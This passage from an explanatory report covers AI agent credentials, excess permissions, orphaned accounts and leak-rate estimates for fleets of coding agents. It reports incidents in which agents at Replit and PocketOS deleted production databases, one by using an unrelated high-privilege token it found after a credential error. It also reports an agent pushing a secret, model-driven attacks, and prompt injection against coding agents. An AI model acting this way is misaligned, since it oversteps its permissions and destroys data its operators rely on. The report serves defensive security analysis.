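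Now suppose that each agent is useful for six months and each company closes only identities that are no longer in use. Once the totals settle, each company has about 600 identities in use, and the remaining 1,400 or 9,400 are idle. Even the company that retires 5% a month has 70% of its identities idle, so a dormancy rate like the one Arrakis found doesn't require unusual neglect.

Datadog's figures help estimate a realistic rate. If companies create keys at a steady pace and remove about 4.6% of them a month, 57% of the remaining keys will be over a year old, which is the share Datadog found in AWS. But this calculation counts replacing a user's old key as a removal, even though the user's account stays open, so the retirement rate for accounts is probably lower. It would be lower still if companies have been creating more keys each year.

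The example assumes that people create all the identities, but an agent with enough permission can create them too. A coding agent that sets up a test database for the tax fix may create a service account for the database. The records may then list the agent as the creator, so no employee's departure would prompt anyone to review the account, and it can keep working after the company retires the agent. The intruders at Cloudflare and Microsoft relied on the same weakness when they created extra accounts and applications that could outlast the ones they had broken into. A company can reduce the risk by recording a human owner for each new account or by setting the account to expire automatically.

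The total also grows if agents create identities themselves. If every two agents create one more while in use, and the new ones do the same, then 100 new identities a month become 100 + 50 + 25 and so on, or 200. The eventual totals double to 4,000 and 20,000. If each agent creates one or more on average, the monthly number keeps rising, and the company can't stabilize the total by retiring a fixed share of its idle identities. It would have to limit which agents can create accounts.

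## Permissions beyond what the task needs

The right to create accounts is one of many permissions that an agent may hold without needing it. The tax fix requires very little access, but the agent's credentials may allow far more:

| Credential | What the tax fix needs | What the credential may allow |
|---|---|---|
| Classic GitHub token | Read one repository and push one branch | Read and change every repository the developer can reach |
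| Database password | Read a few invoices | Read, change and delete every invoice |
| Issue tracker token | Read one bug report | Read and edit every report the developer can see |

This excess privilege increases the damage that a thief or the agent itself can do with a credential, but it doesn't make the credential more likely to leak.

### How to measure excess privilege

The usual measure of excess permissions is the share of granted permissions an identity did not use in a set period, often 60 or 90 days. If an invoicing program's account has 400 permissions and uses 12 of them in 90 days, the unused share is 1 − 12/400, or 97%.

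Companies can calculate the share of unused permissions from their logs, but it is a poor guide to what an account needs, because some necessary actions are rare. Suppose that eight of the 388 unused permissions are for restoring backups and closing the books at the end of the year. Counting those eight as needed lowers the excess only from 97% to 95%. But an administrator who removed all 388 would discover the mistake when the company tried to close its books or restore a backup during an outage.

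The measure also gives a dangerous permission the same weight as a harmless one. If the administrator removes 380 unused permissions to view settings but leaves the right to delete the database, the unused share falls from 97% to 40%, and a thief can still delete the database. Microsoft has an index that also considers access to high-risk resources, but its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) classes more than half of over 40,000 cloud permissions as high-risk, so that category still contains more than 20,000 permissions.

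Even a permission in regular use can be too broad. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a worker who is allowed to read documents and reads one. That counts as using 100% of the permission, whether it covers one document or 1,000. Likewise, an agent that reads three invoices counts as fully using its permission to read all of them. Oso, which sells access control software, therefore also measured how much of the sensitive data within their reach workers opened, and found that they opened 9% of it in 90 days.

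### What the large studies found

Microsoft's series began with the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* succeeded the 2023 edition. Microsoft's data come from companies that had it assess their risks or used its tool for managing permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of cloud identities in 2022. Oso produced its 2026 report with Cyera, a data security company.

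| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 150 organizations | More than 90% of identities used under 5% of their permissions |
| Unit 42, 2022 | Over 680,000 identities at 200 organizations | 99% had permissions they hadn't used for at least 60 days |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of their permissions; machine identities used under 5% |
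| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities in 2023 | Identities used 2% of their permissions; machine identities used 3% |
| Oso, 2026 | 2.4 million workers with 3.6 billion permissions | Workers used 4% of their permissions in 90 days |

Unit 42's 99% is a share of identities, while most of the other figures are shares of permissions. An account that used 399 of its 400 permissions would still count toward the 99%. Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) repeats the figure, again for "more than 680,000 identities". The repeated figure probably comes from the 2022 data and shouldn't count as new evidence.

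Microsoft's averages depend heavily on how many identities have unlimited access. According to the 2024 report, more than half of identities are "super identities", which can use every permission on every resource. Microsoft counts about 51,000 permissions, so a super identity would have to use 510 of them to reach 1%. The low averages may therefore be a poor measure of how carefully companies set permissions for other identities.

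The number of super identities is doubtful. Microsoft reports three human super identities for every seven that belong to software. If half of the 209 million identities were super identities, about 31 million of those would be human. Microsoft counted only 34.5 million human identities, so about 91% of them would have complete control of their company's cloud, which is hard to believe. Microsoft may have calculated these shares from different groups of customers.

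Dormant accounts also raise the unused share, because an idle account uses none of its permissions. In Microsoft's 2023 data, 40% of machine identities were inactive. If the 3% is an average across all machine identities, the active ones used about 5%, so dormancy explains little of the excess. Dormancy matters more in Oso's data, where workers who did anything in an application used 17% of their permissions there and left 83% unused. For an agent doing someone's work, 83% is a better benchmark than 96%.

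The newest figures on machine identities come from Tenable, another security company, but it is unclear what its main figure measures. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* says that 52% of non-human identities hold critical excessive permissions. A Tenable manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of *organizations* have such identities, which is a much weaker claim, because an organization would count even if only one of its 10,000 identities had these permissions. The manager also said that 49% of identities with critical permissions had been idle for at least 90 days. Companies could probably remove many of the idle identities' permissions without disrupting work.

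Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 18% of organizations had roles with critical or high excess permissions that Amazon's AI services could assume. A role is a set of permissions that a program can assume. Such roles may well be common among companies that use these services, because many companies don't use them at all. In Datadog's sample, only 21% of organizations on AWS used its hosted AI services in September 2026, up from 13% a year earlier. The two samples differ, so the rate among users can't be calculated by dividing one figure by the other.

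All of these publishers sell products that find or remove excess permissions, but they used data from different companies and systems and all found that identities use a small part of their permissions. The exact percentages are less useful for agents, because none shows how many of the unused permissions could do serious harm.

### Why permissions become broad

An administrator who grants too little access finds out immediately because the program fails and someone complains, but if she grants too much, the program works and nobody has reason to complain. Oso observes that companies grant broad access to avoid blocking work, then never revoke access they granted for a single project or repair. The incentive to grant broad access is stronger when an agent runs overnight, since one missing permission can waste hours of work.

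Services also make broad access the easiest choice. Examples include GitHub's classic tokens, OAuth's coarse scopes, and cloud providers' ready-made policies. Unit 42 found that these policies granted 2.5 times as many permissions as those customers wrote themselves, and that most customers preferred them. Some built-in roles cover whole categories of actions, so they can gain permissions without anyone editing them. Microsoft's count of cloud permissions rose by 22% between 2022 and 2023 as providers added services.

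Excess permissions can spread when a company gives a new agent an existing program's role, which may include permissions that the old program needed years ago. Oso describes this problem in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records, where companies still manage more than 80% of access through profiles that bundle many permissions. If an administrator adds a permission to a profile for one person's new duty, everyone with that profile gets it. At many of the companies Oso studied, about 5% of users were administrators, but at some the share was nearly 30%.

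Agents often skip this process and use a person's login. Oso's totals work out to about 1,500 permissions per worker, and the average worker used 60 of them in 90 days. An agent with that worker's login gets all 1,500. Applications connected through OAuth also keep the rights they originally received. After attackers stole tokens from the sales software Salesloft Drift, one company that Unit 42 assisted found nearly 100 other outside applications connected to its Salesforce system. Many of them were dormant or belonged to former employees.

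Reviewing permissions by hand isn't realistic. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*, citing the security company Veza, reports that large companies often have hundreds of millions of active permissions. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, permissions are spread over at least five separate systems with different logs, according to Sysdig, which sells cloud security. An administrator who checks only one of these systems may wrongly conclude that an agent's account is harmless.

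Executives may not realize that machines have more permissions than they need. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1* describes a survey in which executives believed their companies enforced tight permissions, because they were thinking mainly of people. Security staff, who also deal with machines, disagreed.

### Agents that use permissions unprompted

An ordinary program follows its code. If the invoicing program's code never deletes invoices, its permission to delete them matters only if a thief gets the password or a bug triggers a deletion. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it may delete invoices because that looks like a sensible step toward finishing its task.

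ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that the training organization SANS found 74% of organizations were deploying AI systems that need credentials, but no single safeguard, such as approvals or sandboxing, was in place at more than 40% of them.

Even a small chance of a bad choice adds up, because agents carry out so many tasks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief steals the database password and deletes data, and that an agent with the same password has a 1 in 10,000 chance, on each task, of deleting something it shouldn't. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such deletion is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a permission that was a minor risk in the invoicing program could become a larger one when an agent has it.

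Two well-known accidents fit this argument. The first happened in July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live records, although he had told it to make no changes without his approval. Nobody had attacked the agent or stolen a credential. It had access to the live data while it was still developing the application, and Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

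In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found a token for the company's hosting provider, Railway, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it turned out to allow almost any operation, including deletion. Deleting the volume also deleted the backups stored on it, though Railway later recovered the data.

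Accidents like these become known because they are dramatic, so they can't show how often agents misuse their access. But OpenCode behaved similarly in Dhuri's small controlled experiment with expired credentials, using a more powerful token in every run that had no rules file.

At PocketOS and in Dhuri's test, the agent turned to a stronger credential after something went wrong with the one it was supposed to use. This evidence supports a narrower claim than Oso's warning that agents can "systematically execute any capability available to them." Oso contrasts workers, who open 9% of the data they can access, with an agent that could read all of it in seconds. Oso labels that comparison illustrative, and neither accident resembled it.

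Restricting a token's permissions can therefore backfire if the agent can reach a more powerful token, because a restricted token fails more often and each failure gives the agent a reason to look for another. If the company gives the tax-fix agent a read-only database password but an old script contains the administrator's password, the company also has to remove that password from the script.

### How permissions limit the damage from a theft

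An attacker with an AI agent can use a stolen credential's permissions very quickly. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes an attack on a Microsoft customer's Azure systems through compromised service principals, the identities applications use to log in to Microsoft's cloud. The title is Microsoft's name for attackers whom Sysdig had earlier called JADEPUFFER and linked to a ransomware attack run by a language model.

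The early June 2026 intrusion lasted about 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *JADEPUFFER-Linked Attackers Used Compromised Service Principals to Delete Azure Resources* (2026). The attackers had two service principals from the same company. They used one to look around, making more than 300 read requests over nearly 16 hours. They then used the other to carry out more than 150 operations in 35 minutes, to destroy resources or collect more credentials. The destructive part took about seven minutes and included over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, and most of the targeted accounts were lost.

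At that pace, the attackers tried to delete a storage account about every four seconds. The company had a chance to notice the intrusion during the long search beforehand, but no one could have revoked the credential in time after the first deletion. From then on, the damage depended mainly on the service principal's permissions.

Deleting an Azure storage account requires the Contributor or Owner role, according to Detection.FYI's *Azure Storage Account Deletion by Unusual User*. Both roles give broad control over resources, and an application that only reads and writes files in a storage account needs neither. If the second service principal had only been able to read and write files, the attackers could still have stolen or overwritten data, but they couldn't have deleted the storage accounts. Microsoft's 2023 report found identities with overly permissive Contributor roles at more than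 85% of companies.

The attackers also tried to delete several SQL databases, but every attempt failed because they used the wrong version of Azure's interface. The company was lucky, since the agent in the Key Vault theft corrected a similar mistake in about 28 seconds. The attackers targeted recovery locks too, which are supposed to prevent deletion but offer little protection against an identity that has permission to remove them.

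In another intrusion, missing permissions did get in the attackers' way. Microsoft (2026) reports that a group it calls Storm-2949 tried to add its own credentials to a service principal, which would have kept its access alive even if the company had secured the employees' accounts it was using. The attempt failed because the group lacked the necessary permissions. It then took over three more employees' accounts and stole files, so the restriction closed one route without ending the attack.

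### Least privilege and open-ended tasks

The standard remedy for excess privilege is least privilege, a rule about 50 years old that each person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. For the invoicing program, an engineer can read the code, list the database queries it makes and allow only those. Microsoft advises companies to base permissions on past activity, and notes that software identities behave predictably.

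An agent's past activity is a weaker guide to the permissions it needs because its next task may be different. Even a single task's requirements are hard to predict. "Fix the tax bug" sounds like a change to one repository, but the error may be in a tax library that several programs share, or the fix may need a new column in the database. An agent with only the permissions the bug report suggests may have to stop halfway, but if it gets everything it might need, the company would again have an account with 400 permissions that uses 12.

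Using logs to decide which permissions to remove can also make a mistake permanent. If the agent once used an administrator's token to get around an error, the logs will show those permissions in use, and a tool that removes only unused permissions will keep them.

It is easier to list what an agent should never do. An agent fixing a tax calculation should not delete a database, erase backups or change other accounts' permissions. Oso recommends first restricting the ability to modify, delete and export data. Agents would start with read-only access, which would be expanded gradually. A separate account for backups would have helped at PocketOS, because an agent that deleted the live data could not also have deleted the backups.

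Such bans still leave gaps. An agent that can't delete a table may be able to overwrite every row in it. One that can push code could change a script that the build server later runs with more powerful credentials, even though the agent's own token looks suitably limited.

Another approach is to grant risky permissions only when the agent asks for them and only for a short time. Microsoft recommends this, but many companies still rely on permanent access. Every request interrupts someone, and a developer who has approved 20 reasonable requests may not read the next one carefully. Claude Code's "don't ask again" option spares developers these interruptions but removes a check.

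Ganesan proposes that a person sign a "mandate" before the agent starts. It would list the services, actions and resources the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. An agent could pass part of its mandate to another agent but could never expand it. A mandate would have helped in the GitHub MCP case, where one token gave access to all of the user's repositories. But someone has to decide what goes into the mandate, and a tricked agent could still misuse any service on the list. Checking each request against a policy can account for more detail, but someone also has to write the policy.

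A reasonable compromise for the tax fix would be a fine-grained token for the invoicing repository and a database account that can read only a copy of the affected invoices. If the error turns out to be in the shared tax library, the agent would have to stop and ask the developer for access, which would take her a few minutes. These limits work only if her classic token isn't in a file the agent can open.

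## Estimating failure rates for a fleet of agents

Narrow permissions limit what the tax-fix agent can do with its own credentials. A company that runs 1,000 such agents also needs to know how many credentials they will leak in a year and what those leaks will cost. Nobody has published these figures for a real fleet, so the company has to estimate them from older data on machine identity failures.

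### The formula

For leaked credentials, expected harm per year is the product of four factors:

H = L × v × a × D

L is the number of credentials the fleet leaks in a year, and v is the share that work when they leak. The chance that someone abuses a working credential before it stops working is a, and D is the average damage from one abuse. The product L × v × a × D is the long-run average loss per year, so a company could go years without a loss and then have a large one.

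| Factor | Best available measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| L, credentials leaked | 13 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits in December 2025 (GitGuardian) | Covers public commits only |
| v, share that work | 8.8% of secrets in MCP configuration files (GitGuardian) | Other files may differ |
| a, chance of abuse | None; 74% of working keys survive 31 days (Leon) | Survival shows the opportunity for abuse, not how often it happens |
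| D, damage per abuse | Breach surveys and insurance claims | Neither counts the cost of a single stolen key |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar formula for insurers, which multiplies severity, probability and usage. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and several co-authors work for insurers. They expect insurers to estimate severity partly from similar incidents that didn't involve AI, such as data breaches. Probability is harder to estimate because there are no actuarial tables for agents. They suggest that, until enough claims accumulate, insurers test how often each system fails.

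### One thousand coding agents

Suppose 1,000 coding agents each make 500 public commits a year, or 500,000 in total. At 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, they leak 6,500 secrets. If 8.8% of these work, the fleet leaks 572 live credentials a year. If 74% of those still work 31 days after they leak, that is about 423 credentials.

The figure of 500 commits per agent is invented. GitGuardian counted 1.94 billion public commits and nearly 22.8 million active developers on GitHub in 2025, or about 85 commits per developer. Each agent in the example therefore publishes about six times as much as the average developer. A busy agent could easily do that, but a company would normally keep much of the work private.

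The 8.8% comes from MCP configuration files. Other samples had somewhat higher shares of valid secrets: about 11% of the unique secrets stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, 12% on exposed GitLab servers and 15% in Docker images. But GitGuardian says in its summary that secrets in those GitLab and Docker systems were three to four times as likely to be valid, apparently compared with public GitHub, which would put the public GitHub share at only 3% to 5%. Later in the report, it applies the multiple to how often secrets leak instead of whether they work, so the lower range is doubtful too.

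Each agent in the example leaks a working credential about once every 21 months, so a developer who supervises one agent might never see a leak, even though the company has 11 a week.

By December 2025, human-only commits leaked secrets at about the same rate as Claude Code's, so people writing the same 500,000 commits would have leaked about as many. Using agents therefore adds leaks only through code that the company would not have written without them.

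An annual figure also leaves out the backlog of working keys leaked in earlier years. GitGuardian's retests suggest that about 9% of old leaked keys stop working each year. If the fleet adds 423 lasting keys a year and loses 9% of the existing ones, it will have about 1,770 working keys exposed publicly after five years. Such a backlog is realistic, since the median working credential in Truffle Security's 2026 scan was 784 days old.

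### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time.

| Scenario | Secrets leaked | Live when leaked | Live after 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6,500 | 572 | 423 |
| August 2025 leak rate, 31 per 1,000 | 15,500 | 1,364 | 1,009 |
| 4% of secrets work | 6,500 | 260 | 192 |
| 15% of secrets work | 6,500 | 975 | 722 |
| Private repositories, 5.75 times the leak rate | 37,375 | 3,289 | 2,434 |
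| Ten times as many commits | 65,000 | 5,720 | 4,233 |

The private figure is the least reliable. The 5.75 is the ratio of the share of internal repositories in which GitGuardian found secrets to the share of public ones. Repositories collect secrets over years, so the ratio for individual commits could be quite different. Far fewer people can see a secret in a private repository, so more leaks need not mean more harm.

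The formula only multiplies, so a given percentage change in any factor changes the result by the same percentage. The inputs with the widest plausible range therefore matter most. In the table, the number of commits has the widest range, but a company can at least count its own. Survival matters least, because even if no owner revoked a key, the number of live keys after a month would rise by only about a third.

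The two factors missing from the table are much less certain. To see how much the chance of abuse matters, suppose the 423 lasting keys work for a full year and each has the same chance h of abuse every month. The expected number of abused keys is then 423 × (1 − (1 − h)^12), which is about 5 if h is 0.1%, 48 if it is 1% and 304 if it is 10%. No published measurement shows which of these rates is closest to the real one. The calculation also leaves out keys that owners revoke within the first month, though a fast attacker would use some of them before they were revoked.

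Estimates of damage vary almost as widely:

- IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organizations that had one between March 2025 and February 2026.
- Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports an average cyber claim of about $4.4 million in 2025 for American businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue, twice the 2024 figure.
- Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), from an insurer whose clients average about $2 billion in revenue, gives about $470,000 for claims that led to a loss in the first half of 2026. Only 3.4% of claims did, so the average over all claims is about $16,000.

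The highest of these figures is about 300 times the lowest, and they measure different things. IBM surveyed only companies that had suffered a breach, and one breach can involve many stolen credentials. Resilience's average leaves out the part of each loss that clients paid themselves (the retention), and some recent claims may still become expensive. A few events also account for most of the total losses. Extortion made up 5.8% of Resilience's claims but nearly three-quarters of its losses, so most companies' losses will be well below the average.

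Some stolen keys do little damage. GitGuardian's risk models rate about 10% of working secrets as low-impact, such as keys to test systems. A stolen key for a model provider may only run up a bill, while the invoicing program's database password could expose every customer's records.

The uncertainty matters less for comparing remedies than for setting a budget. If the chance that a key is abused and the damage per abuse stay the same, halving the number of live keys halves this part of the expected harm, whether an abuse costs $16,000 or $5 million. The counts of 572 and 423 are therefore more useful than any dollar total.

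### Harm that doesn't start with a leak

Orphaned accounts and misuse by the agent itself each need their own term:

H = (L × v × a × D) + (O × c × D₂) + (T × m × D₃)

O is the number of orphaned accounts, and c is the yearly chance that an intruder takes one over without using a credential already counted in L. T is the number of tasks the agents perform, and m is the chance that an agent misuses its access during a task. D₂ and D₃ are the average damage from a takeover and from an agent's misuse, respectively.

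The Arrakis Security study gives a rough idea of O if dormant agents are used as a proxy for orphaned ones. It found that 44% of enabled agents had not run in 180 days. If the 1,000 coding agents are the active 56% of a larger group, the company has about 790 idle ones as well. Across all the agents in that study, 19% had keys or tokens that never expire. At that rate, about 150 of the idle agents would have them. Coding agents that developers start by hand may leave fewer idle identities than the business agents Arrakis examined. Nobody has measured c. The intrusions at Cloudflare and Microsoft show that it is above zero, but there is no count of the neglected accounts that intruders left alone.

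The misuse term can't yet be estimated from machine identity data. A service account that runs fixed code doesn't decide to try a stronger token after an error, so decades of records on such accounts contain no equivalent event. Secret scanners wouldn't detect this kind of misuse because nothing leaks, and the service's log would show a permitted request made with a valid credential. Studies of excess privilege show how much damage an agent could do, but not how often it will do any. Nobody knows how many tasks agents like those at Replit and PocketOS completed safely.

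Small differences in the misuse rate, m, can greatly change the number of incidents across a fleet. If each commit represents one task, the agents perform 500,000 tasks a year. A misuse rate of one in 10,000 tasks would produce 50 incidents a year, and a rate of one in a million would produce one every two years.

Testing could narrow the range, but estimating the rate of rare failures takes many tests. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, and ruling out one in a million takes three million, or six years of the fleet's work. By comparison, Dhuri's experiment had five runs per condition for each agent. Tests can also focus on situations likely to cause trouble, such as an expired credential, but then someone has to estimate how often those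 situations arise in ordinary work.

*AI Insider Threat* (McDaniel, 2026) compares agents with employees instead of service accounts. Official definitions of an insider threat depend on a person's access, not intent, so an agent that causes harm while trying to help would resemble a careless employee. This comparison fits the PocketOS accident better than any figure on leaked keys does. But employees' accident rates wouldn't provide a value for m either, because an agent works faster and may react differently to an error.

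### When many agents fail together

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show how likely all 1,000 agents are to fail at once. This could happen if they share a model, skills and setup instructions. Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a working key through a faulty skill. The company should expect about 10 leaks a year, and between 4 and 16 in most years. Now suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes every agent leak a key. The average is still 10 leaks a year, but about one year in 100 would have 1,000 leaks and the rest would have none.

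Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show that a larger fleet doesn't remove the risk from shared failures. If a shared failure occurs with probability q, the variance of the average loss per agent approaches q(1 − q)Δ² as the fleet grows, where Δ is the difference in average loss between a year with the shared failure and a year without it. Adding more agents can't reduce the variance below this limit.

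Shared services can cause the same problem across companies. GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery, a registry that hosts MCP servers, exposed an overly powerful token. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers. A leak rate per commit doesn't include such events. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could affect a large share of agents.

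### Biases in the leak data

Several biases probably make the estimate of 572 live credentials too low. Scanners miss secrets in formats they don't recognize, and attackers don't depend on the same scanners. Help Net Security reports that GitGuardian cataloged about 45 frameworks for attacks by AI agents, only four of which include a secret scanner. The rest rely on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages.

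GitGuardian also excludes repositories with abnormally high leak rates, including those that appear to contain automatically generated code or repetitive commits. This makes yearly totals easier to compare, but it may remove cases that an estimate for a fleet of agents should include, because an agent stuck in a loop could commit the same file hundreds of times.

Duplicates, however, could make the estimate too high. The 543,699 working credentials in Truffle Security's scan appeared in 1,103,438 places, or about two each, with copies in several files or forks. If GitGuardian's rate per commit counts every copy, and the fleet's secrets repeat as often, the 572 live secrets may be only about 280 distinct credentials. Revoking a credential disables all its copies, so the lower number would be a better measure of the cleanup work.

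The companies that publish these figures also sell remedies, which seems to affect their headlines more than it affects their data. GitGuardian emphasizes the yearly leak rate of 3.2% for Claude Code's commits, which would raise the example to 16,000 leaked secrets, 1,408 of them live. But its report also includes the December rate, which is lower and more recent.

Agreement between publications is also weaker evidence than it looks, because academic papers often repeat the same vendors' numbers. GitGuardian supplied the leak rate and the validity share, and Truffle Security supplied the survival rate, all from public GitHub. Ganesan cites GitGuardian's counts as broader support for an analysis of five incidents. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites an earlier edition, but describes the count as "a vendor measurement, not a census."

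One academic study, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), provides a partial check on the leak rate. It ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for known weaknesses, on 675 AI-written pull requests and reported 48 hard-coded credentials, or 71 per 1,000 pull requests. That would match GitGuardian's December rate if the average pull request contained five or six commits. But all the pull requests dealt with security, and a Semgrep finding isn't proof of a real secret, so the study supports only the rough size of the rate.

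### Whether machine identities are a fair comparison

In its report, GitGuardian argues that AI has not changed the underlying ways credentials fail, and that agents repeat the old failures faster ("same NHI issues, increased speed"). It supports this with a breakdown of policy violations among its customers, in which long-lived, leaked and duplicated secrets dominate.

That breakdown can't settle the question. GitGuardian first analyzed this data in 2026, so there is no earlier period for comparison. It also based its policies on a standard list of risks for machine identities and tracked the state of each secret. An agent that deletes a database with a valid, recently rotated token wouldn't violate any of the policies in the published breakdown, so this method would find mostly old failures even if new ones were common.

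Observations of agents at work provide better support for GitGuardian's view. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, one task was to finish a machine learning project that contained fake credentials and push it to GitLab. The agent printed the configuration file, recognized "AWS credentials" in it and dismissed them as "not relevant". It later saw an API key written into the code and pushed it with the finished project. A hurried developer could have made the same mistake, which a secret scanner could have caught.

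Claude Code's saved approvals also led to leaked secrets on GitHub. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) gives Apiiro's total as 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, slightly more than the sum of the counts in InfoQ's article. A settings file that recorded developers' commands in this way was new, but once the file was public, the passwords in it were like any others exposed on GitHub.

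Other failures fit the old categories poorly. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) reports that coding agents looking for a way to share screenshots posted more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations. Text scanners would miss a password visible in a screenshot, as well as the private business information around it. The skills that Chen and colleagues tested leaked credentials into the model's context, and a rate per commit doesn't include those leaks either.

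Ganesan sorts the causes of five incidents into four classes: credentials that any local program can read, safeguards that run inside the agent, excessive permissions, and records that can't distinguish an agent from its user. Readable credentials and excessive permissions are familiar from ordinary software. Safeguards inside the agent are a newer weakness, because text that misleads the agent may also disable them. In three of the five incidents, attackers targeted a coding agent through the content of a repository, issue or pull request. The other two, s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud, were mainly thefts from developers' machines. Ganesan chose the cases to illustrate different mechanisms, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

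The comparison with machine identities is fair for credentials that have already leaked. GitHub's scanners, the issuing service and the thief treat a leaked key the same way whether a person or an agent published it, so the older data on validity and survival should apply. The comparison is weaker for how often agents leak credentials, since that rate depends on the model and changed quickly during 2025, and it fails for misuse of credentials that haven't leaked.

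### Checks against insurance and breach data

Insurance claims are one check on whether the estimate is plausible. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* reports figures from the insurer Coalition. Businesses with over $100 million in revenue had a claims frequency of 5.72%, against 1.21% for those with less than $25 million. That is about six claims a year, from all causes, for every 100 of the larger businesses.

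Security Point Break (2026) reports that Verizon's 2026 data breach study analyzed more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and found that 13% began with credential abuse. That share is lower than in earlier years, partly because Verizon changed how it sorts incidents. If credential abuse also accounted for 13% of claims from Coalition's larger clients, about 0.74% of those clients would have such a claim each year.

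Estimating the risk per leaked credential also requires the number of leaks at a typical company. According to SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, larger organizations in Verizon's sample of ransomware victims had a median of 20 credential leak events a year. Dividing 0.74% by 20 gives each leak about a one in 2,700 chance of leading to a claim. At that rate, the fleet's 572 live credentials would lead to about 0.2 claims a year, or one every five years.

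Verizon's total gives a second estimate. Thirteen percent of its 22,000 breaches, or about 2,900, were credential breaches. If 8.8% of the 28.65 million secrets that GitGuardian found in 2025 worked, about 2.5 million were live. That is roughly one known credential breach for every 900 live secrets. At that rate, the fleet would have about 0.65 breaches a year, or one every 18 months.

Neither calculation is reliable enough to set a budget. Many of the credentials behind these breaches were probably people's passwords rather than machine keys, which biases both estimates upward. Verizon's data also omits some breaches, which biases the second estimate downward. Ransomware victims may leak more credentials than other companies, and if so, the first estimate understates the risk of each leak. The lower frequency implies expected harm of about $100,000 a year at Resilience's average of $470,000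 per loss, and the higher one implies about $3.2 million at IBM's $4.99 million.

Both frequencies are far below the 48 abuses a year that a monthly chance of 1% would produce. Either the true chance is much lower, or most abuse never becomes a known breach or an insurance claim. The second explanation is quite likely for stolen AI keys, because a company may pay the bill and replace the key.

Verizon's data on how long leaked secrets go unfixed only partly match the example. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports a median of 94 days to fix leaked secrets found in GitHub repositories. If owners fixed them at a steady rate, about 80% would still work after 31 days, close to Leon's 74%. But half would be fixed within 94 days, whereas GitGuardian found that nearly 70% of its keys still worked after two years or more. Verizon's median may cover only secrets that someone eventually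 fixed.

Research on insuring agents doesn't yet provide an independent failure rate. Xu and colleagues note that no closed claim histories exist for AI agents. They used 10,037 recorded security incidents to check that they had covered the main types of loss, and 31 public cases to set the scale of damage. Their most useful finding for a fleet is that the same agent can be harmless in a test environment but ruinous in a financial system. In their simulation, charging every customer the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while a price based on the customer and the agent's actions missed by $569. The simulated losses came from the paper's own rules, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a company should still avoid using one damage figure for all its agents. Public incident databases rarely give exact costs, as Trout and colleagues point out,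 so they are little help in estimating damage.

The insurer Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection, misuse of agents or other attacks specific to AI in the first half of 2026. It traced 85.3% of losses to social engineering, in which someone believed a fraudulent message, call or request. This is good evidence that agents were not yet a major source of insured losses, at least among its clients, but weaker evidence about leaked keys. If an agent publishes a database password and a thief uses it months later, the insurer may see only a theft with a stolen password and never learn that an agent was involved.

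## Short-lived tokens

Someone who finds an invoicing program's database password months after it leaked can probably still log in with it. A short-lived token would no longer work by then, because it expires within minutes or hours even if nobody notices the leak. It offers less protection against an attacker who acts within minutes, especially if the token lasts for hours.

### How a program gets a token

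Suppose the company replaces the database password with tokens that last ten minutes. Before its first query, the agent's software requests a token from an authorization server, which issues tokens for the company's services. The software must prove its identity, for example with a client secret (a password for programs) or a signature made with a private key, and specify the service and permissions the agent needs. If the company's rules allow the request, the server returns a signed token, and the software attaches it to each query.

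| Field in the token | Example | What the database checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | The signature matches that server's public key |
| Audience | The invoice database | The token is for this database |
| Scope | Read invoices | The query needs no other permission |
| Expiry | 12:10 p.m. | That time has not passed |
| Subject | The developer | She may see these invoices |
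| Actor | The tax-fix agent | The agent may act for her |

The audience field prevents a dishonest service from using the tokens it receives to log in elsewhere. MCP has required servers to check this field since June 2025, according to Zhou and colleagues.

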